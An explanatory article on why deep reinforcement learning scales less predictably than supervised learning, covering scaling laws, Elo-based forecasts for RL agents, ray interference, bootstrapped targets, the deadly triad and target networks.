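# Why deep reinforcement learning scales worse than supervised learning

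## What does it mean for a learning method to scale, and how does reinforcement learning work?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deep RL uses a neural network to choose the actions, predict their consequences, or both. Deep RL became famous in the mid-2010s, when the deep Q-network outplayed humans at several Atari video games. It has since produced strong players of Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, and AI companies now use RL to train language models to reason.

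Over the same years, the rest of deep learning advanced largely through larger networks, more data and more computation. Results improved steadily, and engineers could forecast by how much. In deep RL, the same steps often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, still described the study of scaling in deep RL as nascent.

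### Supervised learning and scaling laws

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "lorry". The network predicts a label for each photograph, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction is, and an optimiser shifts the network's parameters (its adjustable numerical weights) a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models learn from raw text in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, since the right answer at each position is the next word or word fragment. In both cases, the examples and their right answers stay the same throughout training.

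A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance, or the best training settings, from model size, data or compute. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. With enough data and training, the loss on new text followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

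$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. This is a power law because multiplying $N$ by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. A loss of 3.00 would fall to about 2.85 after one doubling and 2.70 after two. The gains are small and shrink with each doubling, but a planner can calculate them in advance.

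More recent versions add a floor to the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fits $L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, $A$ is a fitted constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest of the loss falls. Each doubling of the model size $N$ then shrinks only the part of the loss above $E$ by a constant factor. Leaving out $E$ can make $\alpha$ look less than half as large as it is.

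Even in supervised learning, model size and data have to grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing one while holding the other fixed brings diminishing returns, and that an eightfold increase in model size requires roughly five times the data. A fair comparison with RL has to allow for this, since an RL agent that gains nothing from a larger network may be short of data.

Engineers use these laws to plan large training runs from small ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) list what engineers should be able to learn from a law before a large run begins: how good the result will be, how to divide the compute between model size and data, and which settings to use, such as the learning rate. They also argue that a law's value lies in prediction, so a curve that fits the small runs must also predict the results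 of larger ones. This standard is demanding but sensible, because almost any smooth curve will fit a handful of points.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In RL, an agent learns by acting in an environment rather than from a dataset of correct answers. At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as the screen of a video game or the joint positions of a robot, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and a new state $s_{t+1}$. This loop repeats until the game or task, called an episode, ends. The agent picks actions according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

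What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts as 0.84. This gives the agent a slight reason to reach the reward sooner. The agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so a $\gamma$ of 0.95 means about 20 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

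Most deep RL methods train a network to predict the return. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and the Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The obvious way to learn either is to play an episode to its end and use the sum of the rewards as the label. This works, but the sums are noisy because they depend on many chance events, and the agent learns nothing until the episode is over.

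Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. The return has a convenient property: $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so today's return is today's reward plus the discounted return from tomorrow. TD learning puts the network's own prediction in place of the unknown second part, which gives the one-step TD target:

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $V(s')$ is the network's current estimate of the return from there. Training moves $V(s)$ towards $y$, and the gap $y - V(s)$ is the TD error. Researchers call this procedure bootstrapping because the network's training labels depend partly on its own estimates.

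A toy example in Murphy's overview shows the effect. A corridor has three squares and an exit at each end, and only the far exit gives a reward, which is 1. The estimates are kept in a table and start at zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the first episode the agent finds the rewarded exit, and the estimate for stepping forward from the last square becomes 1. In the second episode the estimate for the middle square becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The estimate for the first square reaches its correct value, 0.81, only in the third. So the target for stepping forward from the first square was 0 for two episodes and then 0.81, although the corridor had not changed. With a table and suitable step sizes, the estimates settle on the right values, but with a neural network they may not settle at all.

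A different family of methods adjusts the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network, the basic policy-gradient update after one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The last term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that state. The size of the step is proportional to the return $G_t$, and a negative return reverses the direction. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) scales the whole step. If $G_t$ is set to 1 and $a_t$ is replaced with a correct label, this becomes the ordinary update for training a classifier. RL has no correct label, so it reinforces the action the agent took in proportion to the return, even though much of that return may have had nothing to do with the action.

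### Actors, critics and stored experience

Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas to reduce this noise. The actor network chooses actions, and the critic network predicts their value. In the update above, the TD error $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ replaces the raw return $G_t$. An action then becomes more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. However, the critic's mistakes now affect the actor's updates.

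Methods also differ in which experience they can use. On-policy methods learn only from data gathered by the current policy, so they can't reuse old data once the policy changes. Off-policy methods can also learn from data gathered by older or different policies, including human demonstrations. They store past steps, each a record of state, action, reward and next state, in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. The buffer is usually a sliding window in which new steps replace the oldest (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, 2026). Storing steps lets the agent use each one many times, and drawing them at random keeps a batch from filling up with nearly identical neighbouring steps.

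The replay ratio is a setting that controls how often the agent reuses its data. It is the number of gradient updates per environment step. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) calls it the updates-to-data ratio and tests values from 1 to 8.

Three algorithms recur throughout the research on scaling:

- DQN, the deep Q-network, is off-policy and has no separate actor: it learns a Q-function from a replay buffer and takes the action with the highest predicted value, apart from occasional random moves to explore.
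- SAC, soft actor-critic, is an off-policy actor-critic method common in simulated robotics, with a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random and two critics to curb over-optimistic predictions.
- PPO, proximal policy optimization, is an on-policy actor-critic method that collects a fresh batch of experience, makes a few updates that keep the new policy close to the old one, and then discards the batch.

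### What can grow, and what "scales worse" can mean

Supervised learning is scaled mainly by increasing model size and data, but RL offers more choices. A researcher can enlarge the actor, the critic or both. The agent can gather more environment data by running for longer or in many copies of the environment at once. It can also make more updates per data point, which means a higher replay ratio. Fu and colleagues relate these choices to total compute, which is proportional to $\sigma \cdot N \cdot D$, where $\sigma$ (sigma) is the replay ratio, $N$ the model size and $D$ the number of environment steps.

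Doubling the number of environment steps, the size of the network or the replay ratio (the number of updates per environment step) doubles the computation required. Extra environment steps are easy to collect in a fast simulator but slow and expensive on a physical robot. A larger network mostly adds work that a graphics chip can do in parallel, whereas extra updates have to run one after another and so take longer. A high replay ratio can also cause problems such as primacy bias (overfitting to early experience) and a loss of plasticity (the ability to keep learning).

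Researchers can also scale the task by making it harder or longer, which increases the demands on the method without adding resources. An agent might improve with every added resource on a game of fifty moves but still stall on a similar game of five thousand moves.

Deep RL can "scale worse" in several ways. Sometimes a larger run costs more but performs no better than a smaller one, which may only mean that something else, such as data, is the bottleneck. Sometimes a larger network performs worse than a smaller one. Since the larger network can in principle represent anything that a smaller one of the same design can, the problem probably lies in the training process. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that added capacity often lowers performance in deep RL unless researchers also change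 the architecture or add regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting).

Sometimes performance does improve, but unpredictably, so small runs are a poor guide to large ones. Zheng and colleagues found a mild case in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. The best model size rose with compute overall, but over part of the range they tested it fell as compute increased.

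Some of this unpredictability comes from how performance is measured. A language model's loss reflects small improvements, whereas an agent's average return per episode depends on how rewards are assigned. For example, a robot arm might earn 1 point for stacking one block on another and nothing otherwise. Its return stays at zero while it learns to reach, then grasp, then lift, and jumps when it finally learns to stack, even though it may have been learning steadily. A jagged return curve is therefore weaker evidence of poor scaling than it looks, but this measurement problem doesn't explain cases where a larger agent reliably scores lower than a smaller one.

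Poor scaling is also different from needing a lot of data. In a widely read critique, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) pointed out that one of the best Atari agents of the time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match humans on the median game. Most people pick up such a game in minutes. That figure has since dropped a long way. Ma and colleagues cite BBF, a 2023 agent that exceeded human performance on a benchmark allowing about two hours of play per game. But the number of hours describes where a method starts, while scaling concerns what it gains from the next doubling. A method that needs a lot of data could in principle gain very reliably.

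Whether deep RL scales depends on a training signal that differs in structure from the supervised one. The targets change during training because the critic computes them from predictions that are still changing. The agent gathers its own data, so a poor policy produces poor training data. A reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it, and in many tasks almost every step brings no reward.

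## How well does deep reinforcement learning scale when measured?

Deep RL long relied on very small networks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) puts the usual depth at two to five layers for tasks in which the agent receives a list of numbers rather than an image. By 2025, large language models had more than a hundred layers.

Larger networks often did worse in deep reinforcement learning. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, trained a variant of SAC on 15 simulated control tasks, with camera images as input and ten runs per task. When they increased the number of hidden layers from two to four in both actor and critic, results improved on some tasks and fell on many others. They then tried skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and normalisation,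 which rescales the signals between layers. These two techniques had made very deep networks practical elsewhere, but here performance often fell again, sometimes catastrophically.

The large networks failed because their training became unstable, not because they overfitted, even though 500,000 environment steps is little data for a big network. An overfitted network has a low loss on its own training data, but on a task where the large network failed, its critic's loss on the replay buffer rose far above the small network's. When Bjorck and colleagues limited how much each layer could amplify its input, the larger networks trained well and beat the small ones on most tasks.

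*Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that performance fell as networks grew deeper, but that wider networks performed better at almost every depth. So even the older evidence supports only the claim that adding layers to a standard agent was risky, not that all larger networks perform worse.

The amount of data can also decide which agent looks better. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared Atari algorithms after 100,000 interactions and after 200 million frames, and the rankings at one budget did not hold at the other. With little data, a plain design from 2016 beat three later algorithms that predict the whole distribution of possible returns rather than the average. Such algorithms have more to learn, so they need more data, and they do better in the long runs. A comparison at a single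 budget therefore can't show whether an algorithm scales poorly or only starts slowly. Telling the two apart requires plotting a chosen measure of performance over many budgets.

### Why average return is a poor yardstick

Average return can change unevenly even when learning is steady, as with the block-stacking robot. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives another example from StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 doesn't take much more. The scoring rules therefore bend the learning curve, and no simple formula fits it.

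Their answer was to measure performance in compute. An agent's *intrinsic performance* is the least compute needed to reach the same return with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose an agent averages 12 points, and the most efficient run that reaches 12 points uses $10^{15}$ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The agent's intrinsic performance is then $10^{15}$ FLOPs, even if it was the wrong size and its own training used ten times as much.

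By construction, the best intrinsic performance available for a given budget equals the budget. That part of the curve is a straight line by definition and carries no information. What remains to be discovered is how intrinsic performance $I$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of environment steps $E$. Hilton and colleagues trained agents with PPO or a close relative on three automatically generated video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. After an initial phase of training, this formula fitted all of them:

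$$I^{-\beta} = A\,N^{-\alpha_N} + B\,E^{-\alpha_E}$$

The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_E$ come from the fit, and the two exponents determine $\beta$. The first term is the penalty for a small network, and the second is the penalty for little experience. With unlimited experience, the second term vanishes and performance follows a power law in network size alone. Kaplan and colleagues had found essentially the same form for language models.

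The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget $C$ between network size and experience. The ideal network size grows as $C^{a}$, where $a = 1/(1 + \alpha_N/\alpha_E)$. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a network ten times larger and ten times as much experience. The measured exponents were about 0.40 to 0.65 in the three video games and about 0.76 in Dota 2. For language models, Hilton and colleagues cite a careful measurement of about 0.50 and older ones of about 0.73, made by a method closer to their own. They don't draw strong conclusions from the exact RL values, because they took snapshots from long runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget.

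A larger difference was that, for the same compute, the best RL network was smaller than the best generative model in every task except the toy digit one, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. RL used the compute for more experience instead. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the long delay between actions and rewards is the cause. Widening the network only partly reduced the need for experience. In the harder mode of StarPilot, their formula implies that an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many environment steps as their largest network to reach the same score.

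Intrinsic performance can't be used to forecast a return that no run has yet achieved, because it converts returns into compute by looking up the run that reached each return with the least compute. A planner therefore can't use it to predict how good a run ten times larger will be. That prediction requires a performance measure that itself changes smoothly with compute. Hilton and colleagues found such measures for two of their tasks. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law. In Dota 2, a rating calculated from wins and losses worked, except at the highest levels of play.

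### Elo ratings and the AlphaZero laws

Chess players have long used ratings of this kind. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$ gives the expected score of player A, counting a draw as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points implies an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points implies 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to every rating changes no predictions. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors.

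Measured this way, AlphaZero scaled smoothly years before the other RL systems did. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learns board games by playing against itself. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

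Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same regularity in Connect Four and Pentago. They measured playing strength $\gamma$, which is related to Elo rating $r$ by $r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, so a power law in strength appears as a straight line when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of network size or compute. Strength grew with network size $N$ as $N^{0.88}$ in Connect Four and $N^{0.87}$ in Pentago, and with compute $C$ as $C^{0.55}$ in both. An agent with twice the parameters, and enough training to use them, would therefore score about 65% against the smaller one. Gains stopped only when the agents approached perfect play. The best network size for a given amount of compute grew as $C^{0.62}$ and $C^{0.63}$ in the two games, within the range that Hilton and colleagues measured.

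AlphaZero's training resembles supervised learning with labels that gradually improve, which explains part of the contrast with other deep RL. Before each move, the program runs a tree search through hundreds of continuations, using the network to suggest promising moves and judge positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then teaches the network to reproduce the search's move preferences and to predict the final result of the game. The loss for the prediction is $(z - v)^2$, where $v$ is the network's prediction and $z$ is the actual result. The label $z$ comes from a finished game, whereas a TD target contains the network's own guess about the next state. The move preferences do depend on the network's judgements, but the search checks those judgements against the rules of the game.

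This resemblance has limits. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained the same kind of agent on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Strength rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Reaching perfect play did not cause the decline, since Oware agents with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Part of the explanation may be that captures gradually empty the board in both games, so many different lines of play lead to a small set of endings, which appear very often in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but predicted the openings worse. The gain on endings is worth less than the loss on openings, because even a weak player can handle an ending by search. Earlier in training, the largest network had learned the openings well, but it then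 lost accuracy on them.

Neumann and Gros suggest that changing labels are the cause. The likely result from an opening position changes as both players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game is already settled. Under their hypothesis, the large network retains what it learned about positions with stable labels and loses the rest. This fits the data, but it is at best incomplete, because leaving all late positions out of training did not fix the problem.

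### A scaling law that predicts larger runs

Zheng and colleagues applied Elo ratings to single-agent tasks, then tested whether scaling laws fitted to small runs could predict the results of larger runs. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), an on-policy method simpler than PPO, in StarPilot and the survival game Craftax.

They first had to find good settings for each budget, because training a large network with a small network's settings would make scaling look worse than it is. At seven budgets from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs, they tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on four network sizes. The best batch size grew with compute $C$, as $C^{0.39}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.26}$ in Craftax. To check the method, they predicted the settings for $10^{17}$ FLOPs from the smaller budgets alone. The predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with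 32.3 for the best combination in the search, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8.

Next came the division of compute between network size and data. Here they borrowed the isoFLOPs method from language-model research, which compares runs of equal cost:

1. Fix a compute budget, say $10^{16}$ FLOPs.
2. Train networks of several sizes on exactly that budget. A larger network uses more compute on every frame (one observation from the game), so it sees fewer frames.
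3. Plot performance against size. Networks that are too small lack capacity and those that are too large lack data, so the best size lies somewhere in the middle. A parabola through the points locates it.
4. Repeat for other budgets, and fit a power law to the best sizes.

Zheng and colleagues measured model size as compute per frame and repeated each run ten times. The best size grew as $C^{0.44}$ in StarPilot and $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax, where $C$ is total training compute. With ten times the compute in StarPilot, the best network is therefore about 2.8 times larger and trains on about 3.6 times as many frames. This favours data slightly more than the even split cited for language models, but the overall pattern is similar.

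To rate agents on one-player games, they set aside 1,024 instances of each game and had every trained agent play all of them. For any two agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and equal returns counted as half a win each. This gave a win rate for every pair. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model that also underlies Elo, to find the ratings that best explained all the win rates together. They set the rating of an agent that moves at random to zero.

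The method discards the size of each victory, so an agent that beats another by 1 point on every instance gets the same win rate as one that beats it by 20. This removes the distortion caused by the scoring rules. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. A line through the average returns in StarPilot fitted the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

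Zheng and colleagues fitted the size and performance laws to budgets between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOPs and tested them beyond that range. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the predicted network size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but these errors lowered performance by only 8 and 25 Elo points, respectively. The performance forecast was about 41 points too high in StarPilot and 45 too low in Craftax. Each of these forecast errors corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points of win rate.

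At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, the forecasts were too high by 80 points in StarPilot and 81 in Craftax. An agent that performed as forecast would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time, where a perfect forecast would give 50%. This is good accuracy for such a long extrapolation, but both errors were in the same direction. Between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOPs, agents sized according to the scaling law gained 210 points in StarPilot and only 123 in Craftax, while the fitted lines predicted gains of 241 and 224. With only one budget this large, nobody can tell yet whether the Craftax line bends or that run did worse than usual.

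The largest Craftax run used a simple algorithm and scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It also used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were aiming for the best use of compute, and a fast simulator generates frames quickly. The result therefore shows that RL can use more compute to play better, but it provides little evidence about settings where experience is hard to collect, such as robotics.

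### Why a smaller network briefly won in Craftax

The overall trend in Craftax is smooth, but there is a reversal at the smaller budgets. The larger of two networks did better at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a detail of the game's design.

On most levels of Craftax, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level. On the first level, the way down to the dungeon is open from the start, so fighting is optional, though it still earns rewards. The entrance lies inside a mountain, surrounded by stone, so fighting is easier to learn than getting in.

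Up to $10^{14}$ FLOPs, agents of both sizes hardly ever entered the dungeon. They improved mainly by fighting better, and the larger network had more capacity for that. By $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, the agents had learned to enter the dungeon and had largely stopped fighting on the way, so they could reuse the capacity that fighting had occupied. Extra capacity helped little during this transition, and the smaller network benefited from having seen more frames for the same compute. The larger network later regained its lead.

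The success rates for each achievement support this account, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture. In supervised learning, a model has to fit a growing set of examples, and none of them drops out because the model has improved. In RL, what an agent needs to know changes when its behaviour does.

Zheng and colleagues compare the episode to *ray interference*, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues had described in much simpler tasks in *Ray Interference* (2019). It arises when two conditions hold together. First, skills interfere with each other because they share parameters, so an update that improves one damages another. Second, the agent's performance affects the data it learns from, so an agent that is bad at something rarely produces the experience it needs to improve.

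Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, action 2 earns it in the second, and everything else earns nothing. There are no delays, no chance events and no bootstrapping. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in each situation. The policy has one parameter that makes action 1 more likely in both situations, so it helps in the first and hurts in the second. Under the policy-gradient update, $J_2$ changes at the rate

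$$\dot{J}_2 = 2g_2^2 - g_1 g_2, \qquad \text{where } g_k = J_k(1 - J_k)$$

The first term is what the agent learns from the second situation, and the second term is the damage from learning about the first situation. Suppose the agent is right half the time in the first situation and 5% of the time in the second. Then $g_1 = 0.25$ and $g_2 = 0.0475$, and the rate is about $-0.007$, so the agent is getting worse in the second situation while improving quickly in the first.

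Once the agent has mastered the first situation, $g_1$ falls to almost zero and the damage stops. But by then $J_2$ may have fallen to 0.01, where it rises at a rate of only about 0.0002. The agent almost never tries the correct action, so it almost never receives the reward that would reinforce it, and its learning curve stays flat for a long time. Supervised training has the same shared parameter and conflict, but it supplies the correct action whether or not the agent would have chosen it, so it would raise $J_2$ about a hundred times as fast at this point. Schaul and colleagues proved that the supervised version of the example has no plateaus.

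Agents hit more plateaus when there were more situations to learn. In runs with eight situations and eight actions, they tended to learn the last skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. This matters for scaling because larger tasks usually contain more skills. Using a separate network for each skill removed the problem, as did training on data from an agent that acts at random, because each change removes one of the two conditions.

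The small example matches Craftax only partly. In the example, a dominant skill suppresses one that the agent has yet to learn, whereas the Craftax agents gave up a skill they already had, partly because they no longer needed it. Schaul and colleagues also point out that many deep RL agents show no plateaus, even in complex tasks. Still, Craftax gives a concrete reason to doubt that one scaling law could cover all of RL, and Zheng and colleagues draw the same conclusion. How rewards are arranged in a task can determine which skills compete, and therefore whether a larger network helps at a given budget.

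### What is predictable when an agent reuses its data

Value-based methods such as SAC, which reuse stored experience, are reputed to behave more erratically at scale than A2C and PPO. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested that reputation on 12 simulated control tasks with three algorithms, including SAC.

They avoided the problem with average return by turning the question round. Instead of predicting the return from the resources, they fixed a target return and asked how much data and compute an agent needs to reach it. The answer depended on the replay ratio $\sigma$:

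$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the number of environment steps needed, and $D_{\min}$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. More updates per step reduce the data needed, but never below $D_{\min}$. The compute needed is proportional to the product of network size, batch size, $\sigma$ and $D$, so it is predictable too. A team with an expensive robot can choose a high replay ratio, a team with a fast simulator can choose a low one, and both can estimate in advance how much data and compute they will need.

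The formula holds only with suitable settings. Rybkin and colleagues found that the batch size and the learning rate should both fall as the replay ratio rises, again following power laws. They attribute this to overfitting and loss of plasticity, which worsen when the agent trains repeatedly on the same experience. In supervised learning, engineers usually adjust batch size and learning rate together, but in these experiments the best values of the two were almost uncorrelated. Both depended strongly on the replay ratio, which ordinary supervised training does not have.

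The laws were fitted to runs that used less data or compute, then tested on the runs that used the most. Their predictions held for higher replay ratios, for larger amounts of data, and for the best replay ratio at the two largest combined budgets of data and compute. This is evidence against the view that value-based RL is inherently unpredictable.

However, Rybkin and colleagues kept the network size constant, so their laws describe the effect of giving an agent more data or more updates, but not a larger network. The older failures were most visible when networks got larger. Fu and colleagues later added network size to the same framework. The 2025 experiments also used fairly small networks, covered only agents that gather their own data during training, and came with no theory of why power laws should fit.

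### What "worse" can fairly mean in 2026

Researchers have now found scaling laws for simple on-policy agents, value-based agents and AlphaZero, with exponents for network size in the same range as those for language models. But more conditions still have to be met in RL than in supervised learning before a scaling law appears, and the law then applies less broadly.

A language-model team can measure progress by the loss it is already minimising. An RL team has to construct a measure, and each of the available ones has a drawback. Intrinsic performance can't be used to forecast new levels of skill. Elo can, but it only rates an agent relative to the others in the tournament, and you can't tell from a forecast of 2,267 points for Craftax whether the agent will survive the second level. This hardly matters in chess or Hex, where winning is the goal. For a robot that must not drop things, a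 forecast of how often it will drop them is much more useful than a forecast of its relative rank.

The laws also transfer poorly from one task to another. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a network of a given size needs around 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the simplest version of their digit task to use compute efficiently. They cite a corresponding factor of about 20 between small images and language in generative modelling. An engineer with a new RL task therefore has to run a new series of small experiments, and the Craftax results show that experiments confined to the wrong range of budgets could suggest the wrong trend.

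Finally, the successes come from favourable tasks. Hilton and colleagues chose their video games partly because the learning curves were less noisy than in other games, and Zheng and colleagues reused one of those games. Most of the tasks run in fast simulators and give frequent rewards. Nobody has yet shown comparable laws for agents that learn from scratch on long tasks with rare rewards, where most of the proposed causes of poor scaling should have the greatest effect.

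## Why do the training targets keep moving?

The examples and labels in supervised learning stay fixed, but those of a deep RL agent keep moving, even in a game whose rules never change. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate three main causes:

- The agent sees different states as its policy changes. A beginner in a maze wanders around near the entrance, and only a better player reaches the far rooms.
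- The true values change with the policy. Standing next to a locked door is worth little to an agent that can't use keys and a lot to one that can.
- Bootstrapped labels change whenever the network's estimates do, even if the policy and the data stay fixed.

An agent that trains on observed returns avoids only the changes that come from bootstrapping.

### A chain of five states

A small example isolates the effect of bootstrapping. Five states are in a row, and the only action is to step right. Stepping out of the fifth state earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 1$, the true value of every state is 1.

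The estimates sit in a table and start at zero. In each sweep, the agent computes a label for every state from the previous sweep's estimates, then moves each estimate all the way to its label. The labels are:

| Sweep | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
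| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first state's label is 0 for four sweeps and 1 on the fifth. The policy and the data don't change between sweeps, so the four zeros are wrong. Using the observed return as the label would give 1 on the first sweep.

Real training takes smaller steps, so the labels change more gradually. If each estimate moves only halfway to its label, the first state's label is about 0.06 on the fifth sweep and reaches 0.5 on the eighth. One compromise is to add up several real rewards before bootstrapping, which corrects the labels sooner but makes them noisier when the environment or the policy is random. With three steps of real reward and full-size updates, the first state gets the right label on the second sweep.

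When a table stores a separate estimate for each state, wrong labels do no lasting damage because later labels overwrite them. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so a wrong label for one state also changes the estimates for others. Errors can also pass from one label to the next and build up over long horizons.

### The deadly triad

The errors can grow instead of fading when training combines function approximation (shared parameters that produce the estimates for many states), bootstrapping, and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the *deadly triad* in their standard textbook on RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997.

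The example has two states, and the first leads to the second. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The first state's estimated value is $w$ and the second's is $2w$, where $w$ is the only parameter. Setting $w = 0$ would make both estimates correct.

Suppose that training updates only the first state. Its label is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$ and its current estimate is $w$, so with learning rate $\eta$ the update is

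$$\Delta w = \eta\,(2\gamma w - w) = \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

If $\gamma$ is greater than one half, $(2\gamma - 1)$ is positive, and $w$ moves further from zero at every update. In lecture slides, Hanna uses $w = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The label is then 19.8, which is 9.8 above the estimate, and the update raises $w$ to 10.98. But the label also depends on $w$, so it rises to 21.74, and the gap widens to 10.76. Each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 50 updates $w$ is over 1,000.

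Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If a table stores the two estimates separately, raising the first no longer raises the second. If the label is the observed return, it is always 0, and $w$ shrinks. If the data are on-policy, the agent also learns from the second state. In the full version of the example, the second state usually leads back to itself, so the agent updates it several times for every update to the first. In the second state, the label $2\gamma w$ is lower than the estimate $2w$, so these updates move $w$ towards zero. Updating the two states equally often wouldn't stop the growth when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

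### What target networks do, and what they cost

DQN deals with moving labels by using a target network, a second copy of the Q-network that supplies the labels. The copy stays frozen while the main network trains, and at regular intervals the program overwrites its parameters with the main network's. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this every 10,000 game frames. Between updates the labels don't change, so training is much like supervised learning.

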